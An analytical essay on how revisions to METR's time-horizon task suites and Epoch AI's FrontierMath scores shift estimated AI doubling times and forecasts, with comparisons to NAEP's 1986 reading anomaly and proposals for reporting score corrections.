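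The switch to TH1.1 accounts for a little over a third of the total rise. The last step could come mostly from real progress or mostly from TH2's different tasks. Refitting the same models with and without the TH2 tasks would help separate the two effects.

The trend's starting date affects the doubling time more than any of these revisions. Under TH1, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by a third, from 165 days to 109, while January's revision shortened it by a fifth. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, therefore implies faster progress than the TH1.1 trend since 2023 but slower progress than the one since 2024.

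Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their fits don't use release dates. But the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to be wary of the 89-day figure, because some of the rapid growth since 2024 may come from models passing through an easy part of the scale. Many 2024 models had horizons in that range. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following February, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 5 minutes to 57, doubling about every 82 days.

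Anthropic's models have also risen faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025, which is evidence of acceleration that METR's task changes can't have produced. The index draws on dozens of other benchmarks, though it has its own revisions and the comparison covers only one company. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration.

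### Errors in the human times

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a robustness check of a different part of the method, the human completion times. Errors in these times can change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but they changed doubling times by less than 10%.

An error that lengthens every human time by the same factor raises every model's horizon by that factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. An error that affects models unevenly has only a modest effect when their horizons span a wide range. For example, counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If GPT-4 0314 got the smallest increase and GPT-5 the largest, the doubling time between them would shorten only from 148 days to 143.

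This result is consistent with January's 21% change, because ErnestScribbler varied only the human times and kept the tasks and the models' results the same. The doubling time is robust to changes in the human times, but not to every change in the method.

ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and growth would be faster than the chart shows. For example, if the error at GPT-5's end of the scale were a factor of two, the two-point doubling time would be 126 days instead of 148. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

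Changing the definition of a horizon can have a far larger effect on the estimated rate of progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The horizon becomes the length of the longest task on which the model succeeds at least as often as the testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

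Most of that difference comes from the slopes of the two success curves. If the model's curve has a fixed slope β and the human curve a fixed, shallower slope b, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the point where the curves cross by β / (β − b) doublings. With b at 72% of β, the crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio between 6.8 and 1.9 months. The curves are then nearly parallel, so small errors in either slope also move the crossing point a long way. The 1.9 months is a valid estimate of the crossing point's doubling time, but it measures something different from METR's estimate and is much less stable.

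### What happened to forecasts

The clearest case of a revision feeding into a forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

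They gave four main reasons:

- They switched to TH1.1.
- They added newly tested models, namely Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

The revision appears twice in this list because the faster TH1.1 trend was also one of their reasons for the third change. Their old figure of 5.5 months almost exactly matches the TH1 trend since 2023, and Lifland's new figure of 4.5 months is close to the TH1.1 trend.

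Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Assuming steady growth and a 2,000-hour working year, reaching a horizon of three years would take 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate. Kokotajlo's new doubling time alone cuts this to 49 months, his new requirement alone to 59, and both together to 43. If the doubling time had fallen only by January's 21%, the wait would have been about 54 months, so the revision could explain up to 14 of the 25 months saved. The actual forecast moved by less than 25 months, partly because the group's model allows growth to accelerate, which shortens the later doublings.

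That acceleration matters about as much as the revision does. METR (2026) warned in January that the group's forecasts are highly sensitive to how much faster than exponential growth will be, and that there is little data on this. In the example above, Kokotajlo's new settings give 43 months if every doubling takes 4 months, but 27 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

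The group has since come to rely less on METR's chart. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the time horizon method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The update added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

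The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and Kokotajlo estimated that it doubles every five months. He put current uplift at 2 and the level needed at 20, so uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, which is some reassurance that January's revision hadn't made the forecast badly wrong. But the uplift figures rely on surveys of AI companies' employees, who may overestimate how much the tools help them. When they combined the methods and assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

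Revisions can also make a forecast hard to score. On 14 January 2026, two weeks before TH1.1 came out, Cotra predicted what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Cotra's median as 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The next table shows what METR's various trends would have predicted, starting from Opus 4.5's horizon under each suite.

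| Trend since | Horizon at the end of 2026, TH1 | Horizon at the end of 2026, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend and adjusted upwards because growth might have sped up. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra had raised the guess to over 100 hours.

TH1.1 could not have settled the original question, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and even the 20th percentile of the forecast was 15 hours. The closest answer is the working week that Faisal's article gives for GPT-6 Astra after the move to TH2. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range, well below the March guess, and close to the 45 hours implied by the TH1.1 trend since 2023. But Cotra's forecast was about the software tasks METR was using in January, and TH2 has longer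 and more open-ended ones, so a forecaster who had bet on 24 hours could reasonably dispute the result.

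## How revisions should be reported

METR and Epoch AI both tell readers when they change published scores, but each leaves out things that the other provides.

METR keeps a dated list of updates on its results page, where readers can also switch the chart between TH1.1 and the original TH1. *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)*, METR's embeddable copy of the chart, has the same switch. METR also publishes its analysis code and the data for both suites, which has let outsiders refit its curves. But ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to check whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks.

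The list of updates is less useful for tracking revisions, since nearly all of its entries record a new model. It has no entry for the switch to TH1.1, which came a week before the page went live on 6 February 2026, even though the list goes back to March 2025. The entry for 3 March 2026 mentions a mistake "that affected our measurements" but gives no figures. As of July 2026, METR's January announcement still did not mention that correction, so someone who started there would have thought GPT-5's current score was 214 minutes.

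Epoch AI's changelog for the first version of FrontierMath is more precise. Each entry has a date, a reason and a version number. In the January 2026 entry, Epoch AI distinguishes the problem it regraded from the one it reran, and names the models that got each one right. It also says it did not change the scores on the public problems, because they are only for illustration. The old version still has its own page, and the page for version 2 links to it.

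Neither page shows a model's old and new scores side by side. When Epoch AI raised the token budget in November 2025, it reran "a selection of recent, high-performing models" but didn't name them in the changelog. The version numbers are also hard to interpret, because a change in the last digit can mean only a software library upgrade (1.1.1 to 1.1.2) or a change to published scores (1.1.3 to 1.1.4). It would help if the first digit changed whenever scores stopped being comparable, as it did for version 2.

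### Recompute, freeze or splice

An evaluator with a better method can recompute all the old scores, freeze the old series and start a new one, or *splice* the two series by estimating a conversion between them.

Recomputing old scores makes most sense when the old method was wrong. METR's March 2026 correction is a clear example. METR needed no new runs, and the effect varied too much across scores for readers to correct the old figures themselves with a single factor.

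Recomputing scores is much harder when the tasks change. METR estimates that testing one model takes at least one to two weeks, partly because runs break and people have to check them for reward hacking. At that pace, rerunning the 19 models it left out of TH1.1 one after another would have taken 19 to 38 weeks, and TH2 came out 42 weeks after TH1.1. Familiar models should be quicker to test, and METR could run several at once, but it can't rerun retired models.

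Freezing the old series is the easiest policy. Numbers already cited stay valid, and a change of method can't distort the trend within a series. But evaluators have to change their tests often. TH1 lasted about ten months before TH1.1 replaced it, and TH1.1 lasted about ten more before Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2. A trend that restarts every ten months isn't much use for long-range forecasts. Freezing also preserves mistakes, such as a FrontierMath score that counts correct answers as wrong.

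Splicing needs only a few bridge runs and gives one long series. But it assumes that scores for models without a bridge run would have shifted in the same way as scores for models with one.

Whether testers should correct old scores or start a new series should depend on why they are changing the test. If an old score contained an error, the tester should correct it wherever the stored answers or the models are still available. If the new test measures something slightly different, the old score may still be right for the old test, so it makes more sense to keep both series and publish results for some models on both tests (bridge runs). METR's January update is hard to classify because it both repaired faulty tasks and changed the mix of difficulty.

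### A worked splice

The simplest splice multiplies each old score by one factor:

spliced horizon = old horizon × k, where log k = average of log(new / old) over the bridge models

Suppose METR had rerun only three models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Their horizons rose by factors of 1.07, 1.29 and 1.17, so k is 1.17. The next table applies this factor to four other models and compares the results with METR's actual reruns.

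| Model | TH1 | Spliced | Measured under TH1.1 | Spliced ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 min | 6.3 min | 3.5 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 min | 10 min | 3.6 min | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 162 min | 214 min | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 339 min | 320 min | 1.06 |

The splice is close for Opus 4.5 and too low for GPT-5. It raises the two GPT-4 snapshots' scores, which actually fell. It also leaves the doubling time between GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5 at 188 days, while the reruns shortened it to 148.

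Using more bridge models doesn't fix the problems with a single factor. With all seven models that have both scores, the factor k is 0.96, which gives 133 minutes for GPT-5 and 8.2 minutes for GPT-4 1106.

A better splice lets the shift depend on how strong the model is:

log(new) = a + b · log(old)

Fitting the formula to the seven models gives b = 1.26, so a tenfold gap between two models under TH1 becomes an 18-fold gap under TH1.1. Scores stay the same for models with horizons of about an hour, fall for weaker models and rise for stronger ones. The formula fits better, but its estimate for a typical model is still off by about 30%, and it is unreliable outside the range of the bridge models. For a model with a two-second horizon, roughly GPT-2's, it gives 0.3 seconds, although METR added no tasks that short.

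Part of the unevenness may come from measuring in minutes, because a small change in ability greatly changes a model's horizon in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. A tester could instead splice the ability scores and then convert them to minutes. That wouldn't have been enough in January, because a single shift in ability can't lower some horizons and raise others.

There is also a limit to what any number of bridge runs can achieve. If s is again the standard deviation of the model-specific shifts, and n is the number of bridge models, then:

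error of k = s / √n

error of one model's spliced score = s · √(1 + 1/n)

If s is 0.15, as it was for METR's five later models, using 20 bridge models instead of 5 would cut the error of k from about 7% to 3%, but the error of a single spliced score only from 18% to 17%. Splicing can therefore convert an average score from one method to another quite well, but it is a poor way to decide which of two similar models is better.

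### The reading scores of 1986

American education researchers faced the same problem forty years ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of schoolchildren across the country to track their performance over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 1986 reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were substantially lower than earlier ones, while those of 13-year-olds were slightly higher.

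NAEP officials doubted that children had become so much worse at reading in two years. According to Education Week (1990), they delayed the results, then published them in 1988 without comparing them with previous years. They also tested the cause that year with what was in effect a bridge run, giving the old and new versions of the assessment to comparable groups of pupils.

By then, most members of an expert panel had already blamed the drop in scores on changes in the test's design and administration, as Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. They thought these changes may have hurt "poorer students", apparently meaning weaker ones, and pulled down the average. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, dissented and argued that the decline was real. Zwick (1992) later summarised the finding as a drop that resulted "in part" from changes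 in the order and context of the questions, which leaves room for some real decline.

These changes had looked trivial, and NAEP became much more cautious about making similar changes. Albert Beaton, who worked on both technical reports, drew a lesson that testing specialists still repeat: to measure change, don't change the measure. Explaining one unplanned shift can take a lot of work. The final report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), runs to 257 pages.

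AI testers can't follow Beaton's advice for long, because the best AI models outgrow a task suite within a year. Children's reading scores move slowly, so a reading test can stay in use for decades. Even so, NAEP eventually settled on two assessments, one that keeps up with the curriculum and a long-term trend assessment that changes as little as possible. METR could similarly keep running new models on TH1.1 alongside TH2, but for the strongest models, TH1.1 could only show that the horizon was above 16 hours.

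AI testers can compare two versions of a test more easily than NAEP could, because they can run the same model on both without the first run affecting the second. A child who takes one version may do better on the next because of the practice, so NAEP needed separate groups of pupils. But an average correction is enough for NAEP, which reports averages for large groups. It can be badly wrong for any one AI model, and readers of AI scores compare individual models.

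NAEP's decision to publish the results but hold back the comparison is worth copying. Epoch AI did something similar in May 2026, when it warned readers about errors in FrontierMath 32 days before releasing corrected scores.

### Using shared tasks as an anchor

Exam boards that offer several versions of a test often use *common-item equating*, in which each version includes some of the same questions. If one group of students does better on the shared questions, it is probably the stronger group. Any remaining difference on the other questions shows that one version is harder.

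METR could revise scores without rerunning any models by using the 115 tasks that TH1 and TH1.1 share with unchanged definitions. If an old model and a rerun model both pass 60% of those shared tasks, and the rerun model passes 40% of the added ones, the best guess is that the old model would also pass about 40% of the added tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response method already estimates the difficulty of every task from all the models' results together. Adding the TH1 results of the 19 missing models would give each of them an estimated TH1.1 horizon, including those that no longer exist.

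The estimates would be rough. METR ran the old models in different testing software, which helped at least two models. Exam boards also try to make the shared questions a miniature version of the whole test, but METR's shared tasks don't match its whole test in this way, because more than half of the tasks of eight hours or more are new.

Leaks are a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for school exams. If a question shared between exams leaks, the exam board can usually replace it before the next sitting, and only the students who saw it benefit. The tasks shared between versions of an AI test suite are the oldest in it, so their solutions have had the most time to reach the internet. Every model trained after a leak may benefit, which would look like progress on the tasks meant to keep scores comparable between versions.

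### Keeping scores as first published

Governments keep updating past figures for output and inflation, so an economist who tests a new forecasting method on today's version of old data gives the method information that nobody had at the time. Croushore and Stark (2001) solved this in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* by building an archive of snapshots, known as *vintages*, which each hold the main US economic data as they stood in a given quarter.

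The archive can also show whether a published finding depends on the vintage of the data. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2003) repeated the analyses of important economics papers with different vintages. AI forecasters could do the same, for example by running a forecast on METR's scores from 28 January 2026 and again on those from 30 January. METR added no models in between, so any difference between the forecasts would be due to TH1.1.

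METR's public data let readers compare TH1 with TH1.1, but the "TH1" figures in its January table aren't always the ones it first published.

| Model | First published | "TH1" in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 56 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 138 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 173 min |

METR didn't explain these differences in the announcement. Two are small enough to ignore, but the change for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about 7%, similar to the January revision for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR may have rescored some runs or recomputed the fit. Without an archive of the originally published figures, an outsider who notices a change like this can't tell whether it was a correction or a mistake.

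AI testers would need more frequent snapshots than economists. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 lasted only eleven days in February and March, so snapshots taken at the end of each quarter would have missed it. The simplest rule is to save a snapshot whenever a score changes.

Economists can usually assume that a later figure for the same quarter is based on better information. That was also true of METR's March correction, but it is less clear for the January revisions, which also changed the mix of tasks.

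### What published guidance covers

Most guidance on AI testing covers the work done before a score is published. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Advice on correcting published scores would fit in the last part. NIST asked for comments on any important practices missing from the draft.

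Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into the reliability of AI agents. Reliability also matters for revisions, because a tester has to know how much a model's results vary between identical runs before attributing a change in score to the new method.

In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best-practice document, which does not cover the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but for problems specific to agents it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft and an example protocol by METR. A tester looking for international rules on revising time horizons would therefore be referred back to METR.

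Academic checklists cover the quality of the benchmark itself in more detail. *BetterBench* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices for a benchmark's whole life, including maintenance and retirement. It also examined 24 benchmarks and found that most didn't report statistical significance. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is for checking that agent tasks measure the intended ability, that the grader works and that the benchmark's builders disclose known flaws. STREAM, a 2025 standard for dangerous capability tests, lists what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge the results.

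Following these checklists would prevent some revisions and make others easier by leaving a good record of the original test. A tester who finds an error after publication still has to decide which old scores to change and how to tell people about it.

### Do corrections reach other publishers?

Many people see scores on web pages that copy them from the evaluator, such as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Its record of 11 June, the day before Epoch AI released version 2, describes the old set of 350 problems and doesn't mention the warning Epoch AI had given a month earlier.

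Epoch AI wrote much of that description, and Our World in Data stores that text alongside the scores. The warning was on Epoch AI's project page, so anyone who only downloaded the data could easily have missed it. A tester can avoid this by putting the method version and any warning in the data file. Our World in Data plans to update this dataset every 31 days, so even with no further delay the old scores could have stayed up until about 12 July.

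If the two versions have separate entries, a website that automatically imports the old FrontierMath series could keep doing so without picking up the corrected scores. The old data file should therefore include a notice that a newer version exists.

Labels can also change when another site copies the scores. Our World in Data lists a "Claude Opus 4 (Nov 2025)", which must be Claude Opus 4.5, judging by the date. Someone matching old and new scores by name would probably match this one incorrectly. A fixed identifier for each model would prevent the mistake.

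Epoch AI also republishes other testers' results. Its *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR, but wrongly describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete. The page also mentions around eight runs per model, whereas METR's results page now gives six per task. Readers may therefore misunderstand how METR produced the scores, even if the scores are up to date.

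A correction can quickly reach writers who are close to the evaluator. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra used the corrected figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two days after METR published it. Cotra works at METR, so this example is weak evidence of how quickly corrections reach other people.

When a score is revised, developers should keep the original figure in their safety documents and add a dated note with the new one. For example, the time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was part of the evidence available when OpenAI released GPT-5, so replacing it with 3 hours 34 minutes would misrepresent that evidence.

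### A reporting list, filled in for TH1.1

A good revision notice shows what changed, why, and which conclusions the change affects. The table compares METR's January announcement with a list of what such a notice should contain.

| What to report | What METR gave for TH1.1 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new scores side by side | Both scores for seven models | The other seven re-estimated models |
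| Reason for the change | Numbers of tasks added, removed and updated, with typical faults | The fault in each task |
| Rerun, regrade or refit | Reruns, with two models still on the old software | Separate effects of repaired and added tasks |
| Models left out, and why | 19 of 33, with three general reasons | The reason for each model |
| Uncertainty of the change itself | Paired tests for the new software | Paired tests for the new tasks |
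| Effect on rankings | – | None of the 21 pairs changed order |
| Effect on the trend | Doubling times for three starting dates | Both trends fitted to the same models |
| Access to the old version | A TH1 chart and data | Scores as first published |
| Later corrections | – | A link to the March 2026 correction |

METR did well by this standard. It published the new trend even though this complicated the old one, and pointed out that its confidence intervals were a poor test of the change. Most of the gaps in its reporting would take little work to fill, since METR already had the data.

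The most useful addition would be the uncertainty of each change, which METR could calculate with a small modification to its bootstrap. Each repetition would randomly sample task families and tasks from the two suites together, using the same draw for any task in both, and record the ratio between the model's old and new horizons on that sample. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios would be the interval for the revision. Luck in the shared tasks would largely cancel out, as it does in METR's paired tests of the software.

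An interval of 1.1 to 2.2 for GPT-5, for example, would mean the rise was probably not just chance, while an interval of 0.8 to 3 would leave that uncertain.

The notice for an individual model can be short. For GPT-5, it might read:

> We estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 214 minutes under TH1.1 (29 January 2026), up from 138 minutes under TH1 and 137 when first published in August 2025. We reran the model on a changed set of tasks, using new testing software. GPT-5 is still second among the seven models with both scores. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On 3 March 2026, we corrected an error in the curve fitting that had raised recent models' horizons. GPT-5's corrected score is in the current chart.
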